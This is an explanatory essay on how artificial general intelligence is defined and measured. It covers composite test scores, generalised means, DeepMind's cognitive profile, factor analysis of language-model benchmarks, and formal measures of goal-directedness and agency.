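Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of setting a fixed test, and let anyone grade a system using the best tests available. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two graders could give the same model different scores.

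GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new memories. Even in domains where its total looks respectable, it got none of the four points for avoiding *hallucinations* (confident inventions) and nothing for visual reasoning, rhythm or the card-sorting test. But a perfect score is a high standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents someone "highly proficient" across all the dimensions, and few well-educated adults would get full marks for Raven's matrices, let alone for everything else.

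These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the zeros would probably be higher for newer models. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues relate the card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did well in either harness. But we can't infer much from that result about whether Astra could recall a story two days later in a new session, so we can't work out a 2026 total from other benchmarks.

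### What an average hides

GPT-5's total of 57 is the average of its ten domain scores, if each is marked out of 100. An average lets strength in one domain make up for a zero in another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90 per cent with no long-term storage, but a kind of "amnesia" would then severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

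Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead, using a *generalised mean*, in which an exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For n domain scores, s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p).

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Lowering p makes the weakest scores count more, and as p keeps falling, M(p) approaches the lowest score.

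Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81. Its geometric mean is 0, because one zero makes the whole product zero. At p = 0.5, halfway between the two, averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result gives 72.9.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of p, but averages M(p) over all the values from −1 to 1:

Area score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

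The area score is the area under the curve of M(p), divided by the width of the range. The system with nine 90s and a zero has an area score of about 32. A system that scored 50 in every domain would get 50 at every value of p, so its area score would also be 50. The first system is well ahead on the ordinary average, by 81 to 50, but well behind on the area score.

Here is what the measure does to the published scores. Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the total above.

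| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. The result depends too much on the replacement value. If it were 1 per cent of full marks, which is still very low, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39.

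The area score has a similar weakness. Suppose GPT-5 had passed one of the one-point storage tests, such as recalling the gist of a story. Its ordinary average would have risen by one point, but by my calculation its area score would have doubled, from 24 to about 49. Fourati regards large gains from small improvements in the weakest domain as a merit of the measure, because they show where the bottleneck is. That is reasonable for a developer deciding what to work on next, but it seems wrong for a measure of generality. A model that can remember stories but no faces, procedures or shopping lists doesn't seem twice as general as one that can remember none of these.

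Fourati also argues that the area scores agree better with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24 is close to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. I think this is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores also soon rose far above 18 per cent, so the match may depend largely on when Fourati made the comparison.

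Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks that Google had reported for four models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an area score of 67, not far below its ordinary average of 72. Although that is nearly three times GPT-5's score, it doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as general, because none of the 17 benchmarks tested whether a model retains what it learned in an earlier session. Fourati says that no such percentage measures progress toward AGI if the tests leave out an essential ability.

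### How far down should we look for gaps?

The same objection applies inside each domain. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is itself a total of smaller scores, and it falls from 70 to 19 per cent when Fourati combines them with a weighted geometric mean. We could keep splitting abilities until every system scored zero on at least one.

People can score zero in a domain too. A deaf professor would score 0 for auditory processing. Her ordinary average could still be 90, but her geometric mean would be 0, and it would be absurd to conclude that she lacks general intelligence. So a rule against gaps is justified only if there is some reason to think that each domain on the list is essential.

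Fourati's reason is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and a complex machine often performs only as well as its weakest part. This is persuasive for long-term storage, since a system without it can't build on last week's work, however well it reasons, but much less persuasive for rhythm. The coherence objection therefore seems right about the gap in long-term storage that worried Hendrycks and colleagues, but it doesn't justify treating all ten domains alike.

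### DeepMind's profile

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, also starts from human cognition but doesn't add up the results. Its list draws on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients as well as on tests of ability. Eight of its ten faculties are meant to be basic:

- *Perception* takes in and interprets sights, sounds and text.
- *Generation* produces text, speech, movements and computer commands.
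- *Attention* concentrates on what matters, while leaving room to notice something unexpected.
- *Learning* acquires new knowledge and skills.
- *Memory* keeps track of information over time.
- *Reasoning* draws valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition* monitors and controls the system's own thinking.
- *Executive functions* include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

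The other two are composite because they use several basic faculties at once. *Problem solving* is the ability to find solutions to problems in particular subjects, and *social cognition* is the ability to interpret social situations and respond suitably.

For each faculty, examiners would give a system a range of tasks in different formats, keep the tasks secret beforehand, and have an outside party check both the tasks and the results. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of these adults the system outperformed in each faculty and how uncertain each figure is.

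The result is a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties, so a system's 95th percentile in reasoning would not hide its 10th percentile in learning. According to DeepMind, a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would manage it. A system that passed this test would be a better all-rounder than most people in the sample. The earlier *Levels of AGI* scheme required a given level only on most tasks.

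DeepMind hasn't yet applied the framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* to a real model. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and several faculties had no good tests. When DeepMind announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

DeepMind's list includes attention and metacognition, which aren't among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of their score to speed, while DeepMind would measure it separately, partly because it depends on factors such as hardware and network connections. Both lists are well grounded in research on people, but a system could still do better on one than on the other.

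### Does a machine need human components?

People need selective attention partly because they can't take in everything at once. A machine that could process everything in front of it might not need it. Machines may also have abilities that neither list includes, such as measuring distances with laser light, which some can already do. DeepMind's researchers admit that some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to artificial systems.

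They reply that their list describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. "Memory", for instance, means keeping track of information over time. It doesn't require anything like the separate short-term and long-term stores of the human brain. A machine without humanlike selective attention would still pass if distractions didn't lower its performance. They also predict that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

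This reply works well where we can name such tasks. A system that can't plan will have trouble organising a house move, and one with no social understanding will handle an angry customer badly. But one of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of speed is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and it is harder to name important tasks that require this. DeepMind's researchers say that the link between each faculty and real-world performance still needs empirical work, so for now the claim that all ten are necessary is a plausible hypothesis.

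A list of components could also be too short. Todd discusses the ten-domain score in *Do we already have AGI?* but also judges the leading models weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company. Neither ability is on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and most well-educated adults lack both, so a system could score 100 per cent without them. DeepMind's researchers recommend also testing a system on the actual work, whatever its cognitive profile.

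### Can notes replace a memory?

A language-model agent can write notes to a file and read them in its next session, keep a very long record of earlier work in its prompt, or search a database for what it needs. Its profile of abilities depends heavily on whether any of this counts as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A long prompt uses working memory in place of long-term storage, and they argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. Searching a database can make up for unreliable recall, but they don't think it replaces a memory that keeps changing with experience. They suggest that real long-term storage might take the form of an add-on module that continually adjusts the model's weights.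 They allow internet search in the test of current affairs, as the one exception to their rule against tools.

DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They say companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and the parts may not be separable. Users also get the tools along with the model. But the researchers acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures only how well it searches. And if we call a model more intelligent because a better harness raised its score, we seem to be saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

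A man who can't form new memories but keeps an excellent diary could look up what he promised a colleague last Tuesday, so for many purposes the diary would work as a memory. But he would have to know what to look up, and the diary would be less help with things that are hard to put into words, such as the sound of a voice or the knack of a new skill. Notes in an agent's harness have similar limits, although a harness can also store recordings and working code.

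I think whether to remove a system's tools depends on why we are testing it. To find out why it fails, we should remove them, because they may hide the cause. To find out how general it is, we should leave in the tools it always has, as long as nobody prepared their contents for the test. If the system can then recall the story and use the cipher after a week of other work, it makes little difference whether the information was in its weights or in a file. A long prompt that works for an hour but fails after a week would still get no credit.

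### Does a human test mean the same thing for a machine?

One of the working-memory tests is to read a short list, such as "Dog-7-Apple-3-Chair", and repeat it. This tests a person's memory because people can hold only a few items in mind and can't look back at the list. A language model can copy the list from its prompt. GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory, yet Hendrycks and colleagues blame its poor proofreading and its trouble with long documents partly on imprecise working memory, which the short lists evidently did not detect.

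Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They have checked their tests on people. A student who gets the top grade in physics can probably handle a physics question that wasn't in the exam, but a model with the same grade may not be able to, because it may have seen the exam's questions and answers in its training text.

The defenders of the approach know this. Hendrycks and colleagues generally count a high exam grade only if the model also passes checks for memorisation, such as answering reworded questions, and they keep their two sets of Raven's matrices private. DeepMind's researchers want secret tasks in several formats, so that a trick that works in only one format won't be enough. These precautions deal with leaked answers and, in part, with tricks. They wouldn't have helped with the list of words, where the model needed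 neither because the task was easy for it in a way that it isn't for us.

Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it would miss an essential ability that every adult had to the same degree. DeepMind's wider range of evidence should help, since studies of patients can show what happens when someone lacks an ability that everyone else has. But a machine might lack an ability that no patient has ever lacked, and nobody would have thought to write a test for it.

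The groupings may not carry over to machines either. A person who recognises speech perfectly can nearly always hear whether two made-up words rhyme, but GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and zero for *phonetic coding*, which includes hearing such rhymes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat a machine's score on Raven's matrices as a measure of abstract reasoning only, although psychologists often take a person's score as a sign of overall intelligence.

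## Do scores on different tests reflect one general ability?

Psychologists treat scores on Raven's matrices as evidence of broader ability because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, after comparing children's results in several school subjects. Children who were good at French were usually good at mathematics too, and tended to be more musical. Spearman proposed that one *general intelligence*, or *g*, contributes to all of these abilities.

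In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) is surprised that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this statistical meaning of the phrase. If language models' scores correlate across tests as people's do, the models might have one general ability rather than many separate skills.

### How factor analysis finds a general factor

If the correlation between two subjects is 1, you can work out a child's mark in one from their mark in the other, while a correlation of 0 means that knowing one mark doesn't help. Here are the correlations between four of the six things Spearman measured.

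| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a *positive manifold*. Factor analysis tries to explain it by splitting each score into two parts:

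score = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test.

A test's *loading* is its correlation with the general factor, g. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. The method therefore finds the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the table. For French and mathematics, the product is 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66, and the correlation in the table is 0.67. The four loadings reproduce all six correlations to within 0.03.

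The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that the factor accounts for. That share is 92 per cent for classics but only 42 per cent for music, and it averages 67 per cent across these four tests. In modern test batteries for people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

A related method, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance. It gives somewhat higher figures because it doesn't set aside the variance specific to each test. Even five unrelated tests would give a first component with 20 per cent of the variance. If all the correlations are positive, either method produces a general factor, so the factor is a summary of the correlations and not a separate discovery.

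### General factors in language models

To apply this to software, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test. The early results conflicted. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Scores on their benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that reviews this work.

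Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in models' scores on twelve tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and had 591 after removing near-duplicates. Every correlation between the tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors below the general one but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

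Three studies from 2026 also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer analysed five, on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. *AGC-Bench* covers creative work, with 67 sets of tasks in six domains.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor | Further factors |
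|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | Perhaps reasoning and execution |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% | Not applicable: creativity only |

The creativity factor correlates with general knowledge and reasoning but remains separable from both, so it isn't simply the same general factor again.

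Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores very reliable. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their battery also had no spatial tests, and its three tests of specialised knowledge were so similar that they correlated at 0.98 or more. Partly for this reason, they call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement.

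Release dates inflate the figures too, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at almost everything. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. One factor then explained 77 per cent of the variance instead of 90, and all the correlations were still positive. The general factor is therefore not just a result of newer models being better.

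Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and correlated the remainders. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding, but seven of the ten correlations were negative. He takes this as evidence that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. If five remainders vary equally and always add up to zero, their average correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. His comparison with randomly shuffled data didn't confirm a second factor either.

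The "fall" in his title is a drop in the general factor's share, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. He attributes the drop to companies specialising. He may be right, but each group had only seven models, and the later ones were closer to full marks on some of the tests. When nearly every model gets full marks on a test, the small differences that remain are less likely to match those on other tests.

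### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, because of these correlations.

A plain average wouldn't work, because models take different tests. Nobody bothers to give the newest models a benchmark they would find trivial, and many of the oldest never took the hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assume that

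score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A takes only the old benchmark, model B takes both, and model C takes only the new one.

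| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken (prediction: 12%) | 0 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | Not taken (prediction: 95%) | 73% | 3 |

A's score of 50 per cent puts its capability at 0, and B's 88 per cent on the same test puts B at 2. Since B scored 50 per cent on the new benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. C scored 73 per cent on the new benchmark, which puts C one unit above its difficulty, at 3. We can now compare A with C, although they didn't take any of the same tests. With real data, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones.

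The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable. The published index uses the same kind of scale with different numbers.

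Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. It still fits well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81 per cent of the variance on average. But Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that uses images.

### How far does one dimension go?

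Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, much less than in the studies above, and all its weights were positive. A second component, which was borderline significant, was high for models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, though Claude's maker, Anthropic, may have changed its priorities since.

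The post gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

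Phones show how different qualities can be correlated without reflecting one general ability. New phones tend to have better cameras, faster chips and sharper screens than old ones, and expensive phones are better than cheap ones in all these ways. Factor analysis would therefore find a strong general factor of phone quality. But no part of the phone produces that factor, and improving the camera doesn't improve the screen.

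Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Even this is inconclusive, because specialised training could also improve other abilities.

### A common factor without a common ability

Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, showed that test scores can correlate even if no single ability affects them all. Suppose a hundred small skills vary independently from one model to another, and each test uses fifty of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, and if all the skills count equally, their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between tests in humans. To get Ilić and Gignac's 0.73, each test would need to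 use 73 of the hundred skills.

This explanation fits language models well because they learn from much of the same text. A large library has more books on both law and cookery than a small one, but not because it has a general ability. Similarly, a larger model may have absorbed more about every subject. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score, so size accounts for about 29% of the variance in that score.

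Factor analysis measures only how test-takers differ, whether they are people or models, so it can't show how general any one system is. A thousand identical models would have no general factor, even if they could all do every human job. Models that scored between 5 and 10 per cent on every test could still produce a very strong one. Gignac and Szodorai, whose proposal Ilić and Gignac follow, accept this consequence and would use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive correlations between test scores, which can occur at any level of ability. That matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", but the correlations don't show whether a program has broad competence.

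The result also depends on which systems are tested. These studies cover language models, most of which their developers intended for many purposes. Adding a few hundred chess engines could easily make the correlation between chess and law scores negative, even though the language models would be the same.

The choice of tests matters just as much. In people, Raven's matrices have one of the highest loadings on the general factor. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a version with pictures, the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, compared with 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles. Both figures are very uncertain, because at most ten models took the matrices test and only six of those had also taken ARC-AGI-2. Still, a battery with more visual puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

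### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this dependence on the sample by rating what each question requires, on scales that stay the same whichever models take the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes their battery, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), as 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales of cognitive and knowledge demands. A rating of 0 means the demand is negligible, and the top rating, 5+, has no upper limit. Language models used written rules to assign the ratings, which people independently checked.

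Suppose two models each get 70 per cent on a benchmark. The first mostly fails on questions that need specialised knowledge, while the second mostly fails on those that need long chains of reasoning. The second model is therefore more likely to answer a new question correctly if it is rated 4 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning. ADeLe makes such predictions with an *assessor*, a program that uses a model's past successes and failures to learn how the ratings affect its results. The Epoch index would make the same prediction for any two models with the same capability.

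This is more useful to someone who wants to know what one system can do. The ratings also help explain why a system fails, which a general factor doesn't. But people chose the 18 scales, so any demand they didn't think of is missing. The ratings are assigned by language models and may not reflect what makes a question hard for other models. Even if the predictions are accurate, a model's abilities on all 18 scales might still rise together because of something they share.

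### Evidence for a real common ability

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether models' scores on it correlate with the general dimension. A strong correlation would be evidence for a common ability, particularly among models of similar size released at about the same time, since size and age could not explain much of it. But it is hard to know whether a benchmark is unusual without seeing the training data, a problem ARC-AGI also has. Well-known benchmarks are also not a fair sample, because those on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

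A more direct test would be to train one model further on geometry puzzles alone, then see whether its scores on contract law and journey planning also rise. If they did, and rose most on the tests with the highest loadings, the pattern would be hard to explain without a common ability. If only geometry and closely related subjects improved, the contingent explanation would be more plausible, however strongly the scores correlate across models.

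Early language models provide some evidence of this kind. Training them to predict ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks that specialised programs had dominated, without separate work on each task. But the web contains examples of most of those tasks, so the models may have learned many separate skills from the same text.

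## When does software have a goal, and is having one enough?

A system's test scores don't show whether it pursues a goal. People talk as if a lot of software does, saying that a chess program is after their queen or that a worm is trying to spread. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking because it often helps us predict what a thing will do. We can predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which he called the *physical stance*, or we can take the *intentional stance* and predict it by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018). On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well.

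The physical stance works better for a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The intentional stance works much better for AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go program that can choose moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict strong moves.

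### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into a calculation. A *device* description is a rule that gives the system's output for each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. The observer begins by giving agents and devices equal odds, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D).

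Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if an agent produced it, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the corresponding average over devices.

In an experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and the contents of the square ahead, while an agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The odds in this table follow from the likelihoods they report.

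| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon gets higher odds than the direct route to the magenta one, probably because it is longer and provides more evidence. Random movement fits neither description well, but the calculation has no third option. When the triangle follows the walls, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its path far better than saying that it wants to avoid walls.

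Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. "If the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the odds between the two descriptions should be roughly even.

A worm with one fixed method of entry picks addresses at random and attacks the same software flaw at each one. If every machine on the network has the flaw, the device description, "it repeats this attack", predicts much the same behaviour as "it acts so as to spread". The predictions differ once some owners repair their machines. Suppose we expect that a system that aims to spread would repeat a failed attack on a machine only half the time, and otherwise try something else. Ten repetitions then favour the device description by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

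But this assumes the worm had something else to try. If we count only the actions in its code, repeating the attack may be the best it can do, and the factor of 1,024 disappears. The result depends on what we think the system could have done instead.

### Would it change if the world changed?

A test based only on behaviour could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because its behaviour would be ideal for stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues' method in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

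In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch to going left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually moves the wrong way.

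A further experiment shows that the mouse values cheese for its own sake and its position only as a way to get cheese. If the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reward the same way. Once training stops and the policy is fixed, the program usually doesn't count as an agent, but the training process does.

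The same reasoning applies to the worm, which will keep sending its useless attack even if everyone repairs the flaw. Its author may notice that infections have stopped and write a version that gets in another way. The worm and its author together then meet the definition, but the author did the adapting.

| System | Agent or device, judged by behaviour | Would adapt by itself | Would adapt together with its makers |
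|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About even | No | Yes |
| Worm with one method of entry | Device, if it could have tried something else | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent | No | Yes |

The clearest disagreement about whether software has a goal is over AlphaGo's neural network. We can predict its moves very well by assuming its goal is to win, but if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would still play for more territory. Attributing a goal to a program can therefore predict its behaviour in familiar circumstances but fail when they change. Someone defending a computer network needs to know how a program will behave when circumstances change.

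A model with fixed weights can still adapt in Kenton and colleagues' sense. They class humans as agents because people usually change what they do when told that their actions now have different consequences. A language-model agent meets the same standard if it uses two commands correctly after a user tells it that their effects have been swapped.

### How much does a goal predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The score measures how much better a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. A utility function alone doesn't specify how well the system achieves desirable outcomes, so the method considers every level of success the system could have. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it,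 to avoid assuming anything else about the system. The score is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* because *entropy* is a measure of randomness.

In their main example, a mouse sees some cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted probability of going towards the cheese is then

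e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the prediction is 0.5, and as β grows it approaches 1. The best fit is β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

To measure how good this prediction is, we take the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. Here are the scores for some other mice.

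| Share of the time the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off would also get 0.69 for that choice, the maximum for any choice between two options. A longer series of choices allows a higher total because it gives more chances to see evidence of a goal. An easier goal lowers the score. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a program had to reach a target area on a grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy for each size scored lower, because more policies would do well by chance.

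### Does having a goal depend on who is looking?

All these methods require the observer to make choices, such as which goals to consider, which outcomes to measure, and whether to count the system's makers as part of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand.

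A fixed policy counts as adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if the policy itself must change. Goals are even easier to find if we want to find them. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". A utility function that rates all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour.

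Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add that it is hard to say which goal a system has. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each goal would lead the mouse to behave the same way in the maze, but differently in a grocery shop. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze without cheese, where looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' score is then zero whatever the mouse does. This second objection seems less serious, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence about a goal and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean the goal is absent.

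Another way to look for a goal is to examine the system's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then tried to train another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. But sorting data points isn't much like pursuing a goal. Other researchers have looked for goals in a network's internal activity while it runs, which may be more informative than its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

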